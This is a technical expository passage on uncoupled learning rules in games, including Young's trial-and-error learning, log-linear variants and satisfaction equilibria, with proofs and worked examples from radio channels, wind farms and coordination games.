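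If this lowers nobody else's payoff, the others are either unaffected or hopeful, and the players settle again after one more period without experiments. No benchmark payoff has fallen and at least one has risen. Such steps cannot continue forever in a finite game, so the path either ends at an equilibrium or reaches an experiment that lowers someone else's payoff. After such an experiment, the player whose payoff fell becomes watchful and, if the same actions are played again, discontent.

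### How discontent spreads

Once one player is discontent, the path makes everyone else discontent as well. This is possible because interdependence guarantees that the group D of players who are already discontent can change the payoff of some player j outside D by switching to another combination of actions.

If the switch lowers j's payoff, the members of D play the new combination twice, and j becomes watchful and then discontent. If the switch raises j's payoff, they play the new combination twice so that j comes to expect the higher payoff, and then go back to their old actions for two periods. Player j's payoff then falls below what it expects, so it again becomes watchful and then discontent.

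Three players sharing two channels illustrate both cases. A player gets 1 if it is alone on its channel and 0 otherwise. Suppose player 1 is discontent and its benchmark action is channel 1. Player 2 is content on channel 1 with a benchmark payoff of 0, and player 3 is content on channel 2 with a benchmark payoff of 1.

| Period | Player 1 draws | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Channel 2 | Gets 1, becomes hopeful | Gets 0, becomes watchful |
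| 2 | Channel 2 | Gets 1, becomes content and now expects 1 | Gets 0, becomes discontent |
| 3 | Channel 1 | Gets 0, becomes watchful | Searches |
| 4 | Channel 1 | Gets 0, becomes discontent | Searches |

After four periods all three players are searching. This requires player 1 to draw the right channels and remain discontent throughout, and player 3 to accept nothing in periods 3 and 4. The response function φ must therefore stay a fixed distance below one. If discontent players nearly always accepted the first action they tried, this sequence might become less likely as ε shrank, in which case its resistance would no longer be zero.

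When all players are discontent, they may each draw their action from the same equilibrium in a single period and accept it. If no player has more than m actions and φ is never below some number b, the probability of this is at least (b/m)ⁿ. This bound does not depend on ε, so the path has zero resistance, but the probability can be tiny. For ten players with three actions each and an acceptance probability of one half, a given equilibrium is reached this way about once in 60 million periods of search. The theorem only needs this path to exist, and players may usually find an equilibrium in other ways.

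### Exchanging the edges of a tree

The proof now combines two facts. Every state that is not an equilibrium state has an easy path to one that is, and every path from an equilibrium state to different benchmarks has a resistance of at least two.

The three-state example shows how they fit together. The only tree rooted at collision consists of the arrows from equilibrium to search and from search to collision, with a total resistance of 2. Adding the easy arrow from collision to equilibrium, which has a resistance of 1, gives all three states an outgoing arrow and creates a loop. Removing the arrow from equilibrium to search, which has a resistance of 2, leaves a tree rooted at equilibrium with a total resistance of 1.

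Young does the same in general. Let z be any state that is not an equilibrium state, and take the tree rooted at z with the least total resistance. Add the easy path from z to an equilibrium state e, and delete any old outgoing arrows from the states on this path, except at e. Each replacement has no more resistance than the old arrow, because an easy transition has the lowest resistance of any transition out of its state. The former root z had no outgoing arrow, and its new one has resistance at most 1, so the total rises by at most 1.

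Young next follows the old arrows from e until they first reach a state with different benchmarks. This stretch has a total resistance of at least 2, and he removes it. The states in between differ from e only in the players' moods, so the process can return from each of them directly to e at zero resistance, and he gives each an arrow to e. The result is a tree rooted at e with a total resistance at least 1 lower than the original tree's. So no state outside equilibrium can have the lowest potential, and every stochastically stable state is an equilibrium state.

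If the chain has several groups of states that it can never leave after entering, Young applies the argument to each group separately. The easy paths ensure that each group contains an equilibrium state.

The share of time that the chain spends in equilibrium states tends to one as ε goes to zero. Players sometimes experiment in these states, but all n of them play their benchmark actions with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which also tends to one. The share of periods in which they play an equilibrium therefore exceeds 1 − δ once ε is small enough.

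How small ε must be depends on the game, and the theorem gives no formula for it. The proof compares powers of ε and ignores their coefficients, which can be very large or very small. The same ε may therefore give quite different results in two games, even though the theorem covers both.

Players may have different response functions, and a discontent player may favour some actions over others as long as every action keeps a minimum probability. Players may also experiment at different rates, provided these rates go to zero in proportion to one another. If one player's rate were ε² instead of ε, a single experiment by that player would have resistance two. A profile in which only this player could gain by switching actions might then last as long as an equilibrium.

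### Why two players need no extra condition

Interdependence enters the proof only where discontent spreads. For two players, Young replaces this step with an argument about best replies.

Suppose first that a sequence of best replies, with one player moving at a time, leads from the current profile to an equilibrium. The players can follow this sequence through single experiments. A player whose payoff falls when the other player moves may become discontent, but it can draw its current action again and accept it, which settles the players at the new profile.

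Otherwise, the best replies must lead into a cycle. The players take turns to move, and each move raises the mover's payoff. Because payoffs return to their starting values at the end of the cycle, each player's payoff must also fall at some point, and it can only fall when the other player moves. One player therefore becomes discontent, and Young shows that that player can always make the other discontent too.

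In the three-by-three game with a single equilibrium at Bottom–Right, play starts to escape the cycle when player 2 moves to Centre. This move makes player 1 discontent, and player 1's search then makes player 2 discontent. The two can then jump to the equilibrium together.

A player with a constant payoff does not prevent a two-player game from reaching equilibrium. Every action is a best reply for that player, so the two players are at an equilibrium as soon as the other one finds a best reply.

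### A third player who never has a reason to move

With three players, the same indifference can keep play away from equilibrium. Young describes a game in which each player has two actions and player 3's payoff never changes. Player 3's action decides which of two games the others play. In one, their best replies form a cycle, and in the other they have an equilibrium. The following payoffs, for players 1 and 2 in that order, fit this description.

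| | Player 3 on A: Left | Player 3 on A: Right | Player 3 on B: Left | Player 3 on B: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

When player 3 chooses A, either player 1 or player 2 can always gain by switching. When player 3 chooses B, Up is better for player 1 and Right is better for player 2, whatever the other does. The only pure Nash equilibrium is Up–Right with B.

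Suppose that player 3 starts out content with A. It occasionally tries B, but never gets a higher payoff and so never adopts it. Players 1 and 2 cannot make it watchful, and they may search forever without finding an equilibrium, because none exists while player 3 stays with A. Play reaches the equilibrium, Up–Right with B, only when players 1 and 2 happen to be at Up–Right during one of player 3's experiments, which can account for at most a share ε of all periods. At ε = 0.02, play is away from equilibrium at least 98% of the time. If player 3 starts out content with B instead, the others soon find the equilibrium.

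The game is not interdependent, because players 1 and 2 together cannot affect player 3's payoff. A very small change would free them. If player 3 got an extra 0.001 whenever player 1 chose Up, player 1 could raise and then lower player 3's payoff while searching, and so make player 3 discontent. Any difference is enough, because the rule compares payoffs exactly.

Young remarks that interdependence is "somewhat stronger than necessary". His example is players who fall into separate groups that don't influence one another. The whole game is then not interdependent, but if the players within each group are, each group finds its own equilibrium. Two pairs of radios playing the two-channel game in different cities are an example.

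The result also holds for the game with three players and two channels, even though that game does not satisfy the condition. When all three players are on channel 1, one player alone cannot change the payoff of either of the others, because those two still collide if it leaves. But the player who leaves gets a channel to itself, and nobody can then gain by moving. A single experiment therefore leads from any settled profile outside equilibrium to an equilibrium, so discontent never has to spread. Young does not look for the weakest sufficient condition for three or more players.

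### Small differences in payoff and mixed equilibria

Young extends the theorem to players who ignore small changes, as a commuter might ignore a four-second delay. Each player has a tolerance τ and becomes hopeful or watchful only if its payoff differs from the benchmark by more than τ. The result now concerns a *τ-equilibrium*, an action profile at which no player can gain more than τ by changing its action alone. The condition on the game is also stricter: any group short of all players must be able to change an outsider's payoff by more than τ. The player with the extra 0.001 would fail this test at any tolerance above 0.001. Young states that, under these conditions, an argument very similar to the original one shows that the players are at a τ-equilibrium nearly all the time when ε is low enough.

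The definition seems to need an additional rule that players reject experiments that gain them τ or less. Young applies the tolerance to changes in mood but does not mention experiments, so a content player would still adopt any action that brings even a slight gain. At a τ-equilibrium that is not an exact equilibrium, a single experiment could then change the benchmarks, and leaving would take one experiment instead of two. With the additional rule, leaving again takes two.

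Mixed equilibria are harder to reach by this method. When players randomise, a player learns little from a single payoff, so each would have to average its payoffs over many periods before changing its mood or its strategy. Because these averages vary by chance, a player could become discontent when nobody else had changed anything. Using long samples and ignoring small differences would make this rare.

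They would not restore interdependence, however. In the two-channel game, a player who chooses its channel by a fair coin toss succeeds half the time on average, whatever its opponent does, so the opponent cannot make it discontent. Young points out that this can happen even in a two-by-two game whose payoffs all differ by more than the tolerance, because a player may be able to randomise so that its average payoff does not depend on the other player's behaviour. He leaves open whether the approach can be extended to mixed equilibria, and expects that any such result would be more complex and less intuitive.

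## Proofs about which outcome is selected

Young's theorem guarantees that the players are at a pure Nash equilibrium most of the time, but it does not determine which one. In the two-channel game this makes no difference, because both players succeed at either equilibrium. Other games have an equilibrium that is worse for every player than another equilibrium, and players using the trial-and-error rule may spend much of their time there. In an interdependent game, leaving any equilibrium takes two experiments, and once all players are discontent, they can reach any equilibrium without another experiment. Resistances therefore give no reason to expect one equilibrium more than another.

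Pradelski and Young changed the rule so that the resistances differ. In their version, *log-linear trial and error learning*, published in 2012, players are more likely to accept an action the better it pays. If the game has a pure equilibrium, players spend most of their time at the pure equilibrium with the highest total payoff.

### Accepting better payoffs more often

The four moods, the benchmarks and the one-period wait stay as they were. What changes is how a player responds to an action it has just tried. A content player whose experiment raises its payoff by Δu adopts the new action with probability

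ε^G(Δu), where G(Δu) = g₀ − g₁Δu,

and otherwise goes back to its benchmark action. A discontent player that draws an action with payoff u accepts it with probability

ε^F(u), where F(u) = f₀ − f₁u.

The slopes g₁ and f₁ are positive, so a larger gain or a higher payoff means a smaller exponent and a larger probability. Pradelski and Young also require that, for every payoff and gain that can occur in a game with n players,

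0 < G(Δu) < 1/2 and 0 < F(u) < 1/(2n).

A content player looks at the gain from an experiment, while a discontent player looks only at the level of its payoff. Pradelski and Young's reason is that a discontent player usually tries many actions before it settles, and its old benchmark payoff becomes less important during that search.

In their main example, F(u) = 0.1 − 0.001u and G(Δu) = 0.5 − 0.01Δu. At ε = 0.02, a content player adopts an improvement of 20 with probability 0.02^0.3, or about 0.31, and an improvement of 30 with probability 0.46. A discontent player accepts a payoff of 50 with probability 0.82 and a payoff of 10 with probability 0.70. These last two probabilities move further apart as ε falls to 0.0001, where they are 0.63 and 0.44.

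### The theorem

Two quantities describe a settled state. Its *welfare* W is the sum of the players' payoffs. Its *incentive to deviate* S is the largest gain that any player could make by changing its action alone, which is zero at an equilibrium. (Pradelski and Young call S the "stability" of the state, although a larger S makes a state less stable.)

*Theorem.* Suppose that all players of an interdependent game follow log-linear trial and error learning with the bounds above.

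- If the game has a pure Nash equilibrium, every stochastically stable state is an equilibrium state with the highest W of all equilibrium states.
- If it has none, every stochastically stable state maximises f₁W − g₁S.

The second part predicts which action profiles players will spend their time in when every profile gives at least one player a reason to switch actions. Young's theorem does not cover these games.

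### The proof through general discontent

Under Young's rule, a random search lasts about as long at a low ε as at a high one. Here, the probability of accepting any action falls as ε falls, so searches get longer. The time discontent takes to spread from one player to all the others does not grow in this way, so at a very low ε everyone has usually become discontent before anyone accepts an action. D denotes the state in which everyone is discontent. The proof compares how easily the players get from D to each settled state with how easily they leave that settled state.

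To get from D to a given settled state, the players can all draw the right actions in one period and accept them. They accept independently, so their probabilities multiply and the exponents add up. The resistance of this step is

F(u₁) + … + F(uₙ) = nf₀ − f₁W.

The total payoff affects which outcome is selected, although no player knows the total or any other player's payoff. Each player only has to accept its own payoff, and a higher total makes it more likely that all players accept at the same time.

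Leaving an equilibrium state has a resistance of 2, as before. Any other settled state is easier to leave, because one player can experiment and adopt an improvement. This exit has a resistance of 1 + G(S), since a player is most likely to accept the largest available gain.

Pradelski and Young show that the stochastic potential of a settled state equals a constant plus the resistance of entering it from D, minus the lowest resistance of leaving it. The constant is the same for all settled states because their lowest-resistance exits all lead to D, either directly or, as in Young's proof, after a limited number of improvements that harm nobody.

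Going from D to a better-paid state first does not make it easier for the players to reach a poorly paid one. Accepting the better-paid state is easier, but any player whose payoff is lower in the worse state must then lower its benchmark payoff. The rule allows this only if the player becomes discontent and then accepts the lower payoff, so the low-probability acceptance still has to happen, only later.

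The bounds on F and G ensure that equilibria are selected over all other states. Because G is below 1/2, leaving a settled state outside equilibrium has a resistance below 1.5, which is more than 1/2 lower than the resistance of leaving an equilibrium. Because F is below 1/(2n), the resistances of entering any two settled states from D differ by less than 1/2. High payoffs can therefore make a profile outside equilibrium easier to enter, but not by enough to offset how much easier it is to leave. The bounds also rule out D, because reaching it from any settled state has a resistance above 1, while leaving it has a resistance below 1/2.

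Pradelski and Young do not claim that these numbers are the best possible. Taupin and colleagues prove a similar result with looser ones. They require only that G stays below some G₀ and F is at most F₀/n, where F₀ + G₀ is at most 1. They also let the exponents fall to zero, so a player may accept a good enough payoff with probability 1.

### A better equilibrium against a safer one

Pradelski and Young apply the theorem to the following coordination game, in which player 1 chooses the row.

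| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 40 | 30, 10 |
| B | 10, 30 | 50, 50 |

Both A–A and B–B are equilibria, and both players prefer B–B. But A is the safer choice for someone who cannot predict the other player. Against an opponent who chooses by a fair coin toss, A has an average payoff of 35 and B has an average payoff of 30. A–A is therefore *risk-dominant*, which in a symmetric game like this one means that each player's action is the better reply to a coin toss. B is the better choice only if the opponent plays B with probability above 60%.

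Many learning models favour the risk-dominant equilibrium, including Young's 1993 model of conventions and ordinary log-linear learning, from which the new rule takes part of its name. *Finite-time convergence to an ϵ-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2024) describes log-linear learning. In each round, one randomly chosen player sees the payoff each of its actions would give against the others' current actions. It then picks an action with probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the action's payoff and β measures how strongly the player responds to payoffs. In a potential game, the long-run share of time spent at an action profile is proportional to e^(βΦ), where Φ is the potential.

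In the coordination game, a player who switches while the other does not loses 30 at A–A and 20 at B–B, so the potential Φ is 30 at A–A, 20 at B–B and 0 elsewhere. At β = 0.2 the players spend 88% of the time at A–A and 12% at B–B, and the share at A–A approaches 100% as β grows. Maddux and colleagues treat the profile with the highest potential as the efficient one, provided that potential and social welfare rise together, which they do not in this game.

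Under log-linear trial and error learning, with the functions F and G given earlier, the resistances are as follows.

| From | To | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| A–A | General discontent | 2 |
| B–B | General discontent | 2 |
| A–B or B–A | A–A | 1.20 |
| A–B or B–A | B–B | 1.30 |
| General discontent | B–B | 0.10 |
| General discontent | A–A | 0.12 |
| General discontent | A–B or B–A | 0.16 |

Players who have failed to coordinate still move more easily to A–A than to B–B. At A–B, player 2 can gain 30 by switching to A, while player 1 can gain only 20 by switching to B. But players leave A–B and B–A much more readily than they leave either equilibrium, and the long-run outcome depends on how players enter and leave the equilibria.

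Risk dominance depends on how much a player loses by deviating alone. Under ordinary log-linear learning, players are less likely to make mistakes that lose them more, so the larger loss at A–A makes that equilibrium harder to leave. Under the new rule, a content player experiments regardless of what it might lose, and rejects the result whether the loss is 30 or 20. Both equilibria therefore have an exit resistance of 2 and differ only in how easily players enter them. Two discontent players accept payoffs of 50 more readily than payoffs of 40. The stochastic potential is therefore 4.50 for B–B and 4.52 for A–A, so only B–B is stochastically stable.

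With a margin of only 0.02, the players spend ε^0.02 times as long at A–A as at B–B, leaving coefficients aside. This factor is 0.92 at ε = 0.02, and reducing it to one hundredth would take an ε of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A steeper linear F widens the margin, but the bounds limit it to about 0.125 in this game, and reducing the factor to one hundredth would then still take an ε of about 10⁻¹⁶. The theorem correctly describes the limit, but at any practical experimentation rate the coefficients may matter more than the exponents.

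Quite different payoff-based rules can also select better equilibria. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025) shows that the efficient equilibrium is stochastically stable in the Stag Hunt, a coordination game with the same conflict between a better and a safer choice. This result requires the players' interests to be sufficiently aligned. In other games, the payoffs that players receive on the way to an equilibrium also affect whether it is stable.

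### When there is no pure equilibrium

In Pradelski and Young's other example, somebody always wants to move.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30, 30 | 0, 40 |
| B | 24, 23 | 10, 20 |

From A–A, player 2 gains 10 by switching to B. Player 1 then gains 10 by switching to B as well, after which player 2 gains 3 by going back to A and player 1 gains 6 by doing the same. The four profiles have these values of W and S:

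| Profile | Total payoff W | Largest gain from switching S |
|---|---|---|
| A–A | 60 | 10 |
| A–B | 40 | 10 |
| B–A | 47 | 6 |
| B–B | 30 | 3 |

The stable profile, by the theorem, is the one with the highest value of W − kS, where k = g₁/f₁. When k is below 3.25, the stable profile is A–A, which has the highest total W. It is B–A when k is between 3.25 and about 5.67, and B–B when k is higher. A–B is never stable, because A–A has a higher W and the same S.

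The players can stay at A–A for long periods, even though player 2 could earn more, because player 2 must first experiment and then accept the gain, and both steps are unlikely when ε is low. A larger g₁ makes big gains easier to accept relative to small ones, which favours profiles that offer only small gains. With the functions from the coordination game, k is 10, so the players would spend most of their time at B–B, which has the lowest total payoff of the four profiles. The rule therefore does not reliably lead to high payoffs in games without a pure equilibrium. A designer who wants high payoffs must make discontent players respond strongly to payoffs and content players respond weakly to gains.

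### Comparing one player's payoffs with another's

Because the rule turns payoffs into probabilities, the size of the payoffs matters, unlike in standard utility theory. Doubling all of one player's payoffs doesn't change that player's preferences, even over gambles, or the game's equilibria, but it makes those payoffs count for more in the sum W.

Suppose two players each get 1 unless they coordinate. They can coordinate on an equilibrium that gives 7 to player 1 and 2 to player 2, or on one that gives 3 and 5. The totals are 9 and 8, so log-linear trial and error learning selects the first equilibrium, which player 1 prefers. If we record player 2's payoffs in units half as large, they double, and the equilibria give 7 and 4, or 3 and 10. The totals are then 11 and 13, so the rule selects the second equilibrium, even though only the units of player 2's payoffs have changed.

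Pradelski and Young acknowledge that the rule implicitly involves such comparisons between people. The comparisons are harmless if all payoffs are amounts of the same thing, such as watts, but harder to justify for commuters, since nobody can say whether ten minutes matter more to one driver than to another.

Their theorem for *heterogeneous* players partly answers this objection. Each player i may have its own functions Fᵢ and Gᵢ, which must be decreasing and satisfy the same bounds but need not be linear. Experimentation rates may also differ, on the same condition as under Young's rule. If the game has a pure equilibrium, the stochastically stable states are then the equilibrium states that maximise

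−[F₁(u₁) + … + Fₙ(uₙ)].

This sum rises with every player's payoff, so the selected equilibrium is always *efficient* among equilibria: no other equilibrium makes someone better off and nobody worse off. In the coordination game, the players therefore end up mostly at B–B for any choice of units and functions within the bounds. But the equilibria that pay 7 and 2, or 3 and 5, are both efficient. The choice between them still depends on the functions Fᵢ, which act as weights on the players' interests. (If the game has no pure equilibrium, the stable states again trade welfare against the incentive to deviate, with each player's payoffs and gains entering through its own functions.)

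Curved functions offer one way to avoid the problem of units. If all payoffs are positive and every player uses Fᵢ(u) = a − b ln u, with a and b small enough to satisfy the bounds, the sum above is highest where the product of the payoffs is highest. The products are 7 × 2 = 14 and 3 × 5 = 15, and doubling player 2's payoffs doubles both, so the choice stays the same. However, the choice now depends on where each player's scale starts. Adding 1 to all of player 2's payoffs changes the products to 21 and 18 and reverses the choice.

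Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2026), in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback*, let the designer choose the measure of welfare, including the sum or the product of payoffs, in games whose circumstances change with play. The players try out joint strategies at random, and each broadcasts one bit to signal whether it is content. A player can signal content only if it could not gain more than its tolerance by deviating, and does so with a probability that rises with its payoff. As in the step out of general discontent, the probability that all players signal content together depends on the chosen measure of welfare. But the players receive one another's bits, so the rule is not completely uncoupled, and the bit is a message between players rather than a report of whether an action succeeded.

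### Maximising the total payoff outside equilibrium

Even the best equilibrium may be far from the best action profile. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 2/3 |
| Defect | 2/3, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

The only equilibrium is mutual defection, with a total payoff of 2/3, so log-linear trial and error learning leads the players there. *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning* (Marden, Young and Pao, 2011) gives a completely uncoupled rule under which the players spend most of their time at mutual cooperation, with a total of 1.

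Their rule has only two moods, content and discontent, and assumes payoffs of at least 0 and below 1. A content player experiments with probability ε^c, where c is a constant larger than the number of players n. If it plays its benchmark action and receives its benchmark payoff, nothing changes. Otherwise, its latest action and payoff become its new benchmarks. It then stays content with probability ε^(1−u), where u is the payoff it has just received, and otherwise becomes discontent. A discontent player draws an action at random and becomes content with probability ε^(1−u).

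Without watchful and hopeful moods, players do not wait to see whether a change lasts, so one experiment can break up any settled state, even an equilibrium. Even a player whose payoff has just risen may become discontent, which Taupin and colleagues find unintuitive. They propose a variant in which improvements never cause discontent, and show that it still favors high total payoffs.

The lack of a waiting period makes every settled state equally hard to leave, with an exit resistance of c. The stochastic potential of a settled state then depends only on how easily discontent players can enter it, which has a resistance of

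(1 − u₁) + … + (1 − uₙ) = n − W.

In an interdependent game, the stochastically stable states are exactly the settled states with the highest total payoff. General discontent is not one of them, because the resistance to leaving it is at most n, which is less than the resistance c to entering it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the potential is 3c + 1 for mutual cooperation, 3c + 4/3 for each of the other three profiles and 4c for general discontent. A player at mutual cooperation could still gain 1/6 by defecting, but the other player's payoff would then fall to 0 and that player would almost certainly become discontent, so the gain seldom lasts.

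The rule cannot do without some form of interdependence. Marden, Young and Pao show this with a game in which player 1's payoff depends only on its own action:

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses B | 0.25, 0 | 0.25, 0.75 |

B–B has the highest total payoff, but A–A is stochastically stable. Player 1 accepts A more readily than B, and player 2 cannot make it reconsider.

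Like Young's theorem, the result concerns the share of time spent in a state as ε goes to zero. Menon and Baras (2013) look for convergence guarantees for the same rule in *Convergence Guarantees for a Decentralized Algorithm Achieving Pareto Optimality*.

### Which rule for which purpose

Marden, Young and Pao developed their rule with wind farms in mind. The operator wants the most power from the whole farm, and the outcome doesn't need to be an equilibrium because turbines have no interests of their own to protect. A common alternative is to set each turbine's payoff to its marginal contribution, the difference between the farm's output with and without it. This turns the problem into a potential game whose potential is highest where total output is highest. But engineers lack the good model of how turbines disturb one another's wind that they would need to calculate these payoffs. Under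 Marden, Young and Pao's rule, each turbine needs to measure only its own output.

Log-linear trial and error learning suits systems whose parts belong to different owners. At an equilibrium, an owner who stops following the rule and looks for a better action will not find one as long as the others keep their actions. At mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the owner would find one immediately. In exchange for this protection, the system gives up the difference between the highest total payoff and the highest total at an equilibrium, which in the prisoner's dilemma is a third of the total. Young's original rule gives the same protection but does not favor any equilibrium over another, which may be enough when all equilibria are about equally good.

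A designer may also care about the worst-off player. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) studies players who form beliefs about one another's strategies, respond to them and test them against what they observe. A player with a low payoff is more likely to form new beliefs even if the old ones pass the test, so the worst-off player is the most likely to upset the current outcome. In the long run, play favours approximate equilibria in which the lowest payoff is as high as possible. If one equilibrium pays two players 7 and 2 and another pays them 3 and 5, this criterion favours the second, whereas maximising the sum of payoffs favours the first. These players must know their own payoff functions to calculate their responses, so they need more information than players under a completely uncoupled rule.

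None of these criteria measures the effect on people outside the game. Wang and Wu apply their rule to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce and can respond to the recent history of the market. With suitable settings of the rule, every stochastically stable outcome is collusive if the firms are patient enough and observe the market well enough over a long enough period. Even the least profitable firm then earns more than it would in the ordinary competitive equilibrium. The Marden–Young–Pao rule would lead firms in an interdependent market to the output with the highest joint profit, which is what a cartel would choose.

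## Proofs for players who see only success or failure

All the rules described so far were designed for numerical payoffs. A player that observes only success or failure has less information, but it may also have the simpler aim of succeeding at all. Perlaza and colleagues define a type of game and a learning rule based on this aim.

### Games in satisfaction form

A game in *satisfaction form* has players and actions as before, but no payoffs. Instead, each player i has a function fᵢ that gives, for any actions a₋ᵢ of the others, the set of actions with which player i succeeds. For a radio that needs a data rate of at least Γᵢ, and whose actual rate is uᵢ, this set is

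fᵢ(a₋ᵢ) = {aᵢ : uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ Γᵢ}.

The set may be empty, in which case the player can still choose any action but will fail. An action profile is a satisfaction equilibrium if aᵢ belongs to fᵢ(a₋ᵢ) for every player i. *Bayesian Rationality in Satisfaction Games* (2023) uses the same definition.

In the *one-bit game*, where success pays 1 and failure pays 0, every satisfaction equilibrium is a pure Nash equilibrium, but not the other way round. Perlaza and colleagues' example of this, mentioned earlier, has these payoffs:

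| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Row 2 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both players succeed at Row 1–Column 2, but player 2 fails at the other Nash equilibrium, Row 2–Column 1. If every player always has some action that succeeds, the Nash equilibria are exactly the outcomes where all players succeed, because a failing player could gain by switching to a successful action.

Young's trial-and-error rule does not favour the better equilibrium in this game. Leaving either equilibrium takes two experiments, so the players keep spending part of their time at Row 2–Column 1, however small ε is.

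### Keep after success, redraw after failure

Under Perlaza and colleagues' rule, players start with random actions. After each period, players that succeeded always repeat their action, and those that failed draw again. Every action has some chance of being drawn, including the one that just failed. The draw may be uniform or may favour actions the player has tried less often. The rule uses no benchmark payoffs or moods, and with uniform draws a player needs to remember only its last action and whether it succeeded.

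In the two-channel game, players who collide need two redraws on average to separate permanently, whereas under the trial-and-error rule with ε = 0.02 they wait about 25.5 periods.

The simpler rule also escapes from Row 2–Column 1 in the game above. Player 1 succeeds there and keeps Row 2, while player 2 redraws until it moves to Column 2. Both then fail and redraw. With uniform draws, they take eight periods on average to get from Row 2–Column 1 to Row 1–Column 2, where they stay.

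### When the search ends

Perlaza and colleagues state that the players reach a satisfaction equilibrium in finite time under three conditions: the game has a satisfaction equilibrium, the numbers of players and actions are finite, and every player has a successful action whatever the others do. They argue that the players will eventually try every action profile, including an equilibrium, because each draw can produce any action.

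This argument overlooks the fact that successful players do not draw. Yongacoglu, Hickey and colleagues (2024), in *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning*, give a game that meets all three conditions but in which the search can go on forever:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Middle | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

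The only satisfaction equilibrium is Top–Left. Everywhere else, exactly one player succeeds and keeps its action while the other redraws. At Middle–Centre, for instance, player 2 redraws until it finds Right, which makes player 1 fail. Player 1 then redraws until it finds Bottom, which makes player 2 fail, and so on. Play could reach Top–Left only if player 2 redrew while player 1 was at Top, or player 1 redrew while player 2 was at Left. But player 2 always succeeds when player 1 is at Top, and player 1 always succeeds when player 2 is at Left, so neither player redraws in those cases. If the players choose their first actions uniformly at random, they start at the equilibrium with probability 1/9 and otherwise never reach it.

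If the players use the bits as payoffs, the trial-and-error rule does reach Top–Left in this game, as Young's theorem for two players guarantees. A discontent player sometimes refuses a success and keeps searching, so player 1 can play Bottom twice in a row while player 2 is on Right. This makes player 2 discontent too. Once both are searching, they can draw Top and Left together.

Yongacoglu and colleagues define a *satisficing path* as a sequence of action profiles in which satisfied players keep their actions and the others may switch to any action. They also show that the search ends with probability one from every starting point if and only if a satisficing path leads from every action profile to a pure Nash equilibrium. In their model, a player is satisfied when it is making a best reply, which it usually cannot tell from one bit of feedback. But if every player has a successful action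 whatever the others do, a player in the one-bit game is making a best reply exactly when it succeeds.

Suppose the players can reach an equilibrium from every starting profile. Let τ be the largest number of steps they need when they take the shortest path, and let ρ be the smallest probability that they follow such a path. After mτ periods, the probability that they are still searching is at most (1 − ρ)ᵐ, which tends to zero as m grows. If some profile has no path to an equilibrium, players who start there can never reach one.

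A two-player game meets the condition if it has a pure equilibrium that is strict for at least one player, meaning that this player would get a lower payoff by switching to any other action. Top–Left is not strict for either player, because each would still get 1 after switching alone.

### When everyone involved notices a failure

In the three-by-three game, a player can succeed with an action that makes the other fail. Duffy, Bordenave and Leith (2011), in *Decentralized Constraint Satisfaction*, study problems where this cannot happen. Each player has to meet constraints, such as not sharing a channel with a neighbour. If a constraint fails, every player whose action can affect it sees a failure. They prove that the search then finds a solution with probability one, provided a solution exists.

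The proof fixes any one solution. While some constraint fails, at least one player involved in it is not using its action from that solution, because the solution meets every constraint. Every player in a failed constraint redraws, and there is some chance that they all draw their solution actions. If they do, at least one more player is using its solution action, and every player who was already using theirs still is. After at most n such periods, the players have reached either the chosen solution or another one.

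With uniform draws from C actions, Duffy and colleagues' bound says that n players finish with probability above 1 − δ within

n × C^(n(n+1)/2) × ln(1/δ)

periods. The bound holds for every solvable problem of a given size and can be very loose. For two players on two channels and δ = 0.01, it gives 74 periods, but seven draws are enough.

Their general rule also lets players remember earlier successes. In a simulation with 11 channels, a player that fails after a success repeats its action with probability 0.91, so it usually waits out a brief disturbance, much as a watchful player does. The simulation used the locations of 81 Wi-Fi access points in Manhattan and required nearby ones to use sufficiently different channels. Half of the 12,000 runs finished within 21 periods, and 95% within 98.

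### Players who block the others

*Learning-Based Constraint Satisfaction With Sensing Restrictions* (Checco and Leith, 2012) considers *hidden terminals*, which are transmitters that disturb a link without noticing. Suppose radio B sits between radios A and C, and there are two channels. A and C are too far apart to disturb each other, so the solution is for them to share one channel while B uses the other. If A and C disturb B but B does not disturb them, only B ever sees a failure. With probability 1/2, A and C start on different channels. They then stay there, and B fails forever, whichever channel it tries.

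If A could also detect its collisions with B, the search would end. B would eventually choose A's channel, both would redraw, and A might then move to C's channel and leave the other channel to B. Checco and Leith prove that the search succeeds with probability one if the graph of which radios can sense one another meets certain connectivity conditions, which they show are common in wireless networks.

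Perlaza and colleagues use the term *clipping action* for an action with which a player succeeds whatever the others do. In the example where only B sees failures, every action of A and C is a clipping action. They show that if one player's clipping action leaves another player with no way to succeed, the search has a positive probability of never ending. This can happen in their power-control game, where one transmitter at full power may drown out the other. A successful player could be told to change its action when it sees others failing for a long time, but Perlaza and colleagues note that this requires more than one bit of feedback.

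The absence of clipping actions does not guarantee success either. Perlaza, Tembine and colleagues (2010) claim in *Satisfaction Equilibrium* that it does for an earlier version of the rule, but the three-by-three game has no clipping actions and success is still not guaranteed there.

Perlaza and colleagues also suggest that a radio could count standby as a success when it cannot meet its requirement, so that it always has a successful action. But if standby always counts as a success, it is itself a clipping action, and a radio that happens to draw it will never transmit again.

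### Costs and impossible requirements

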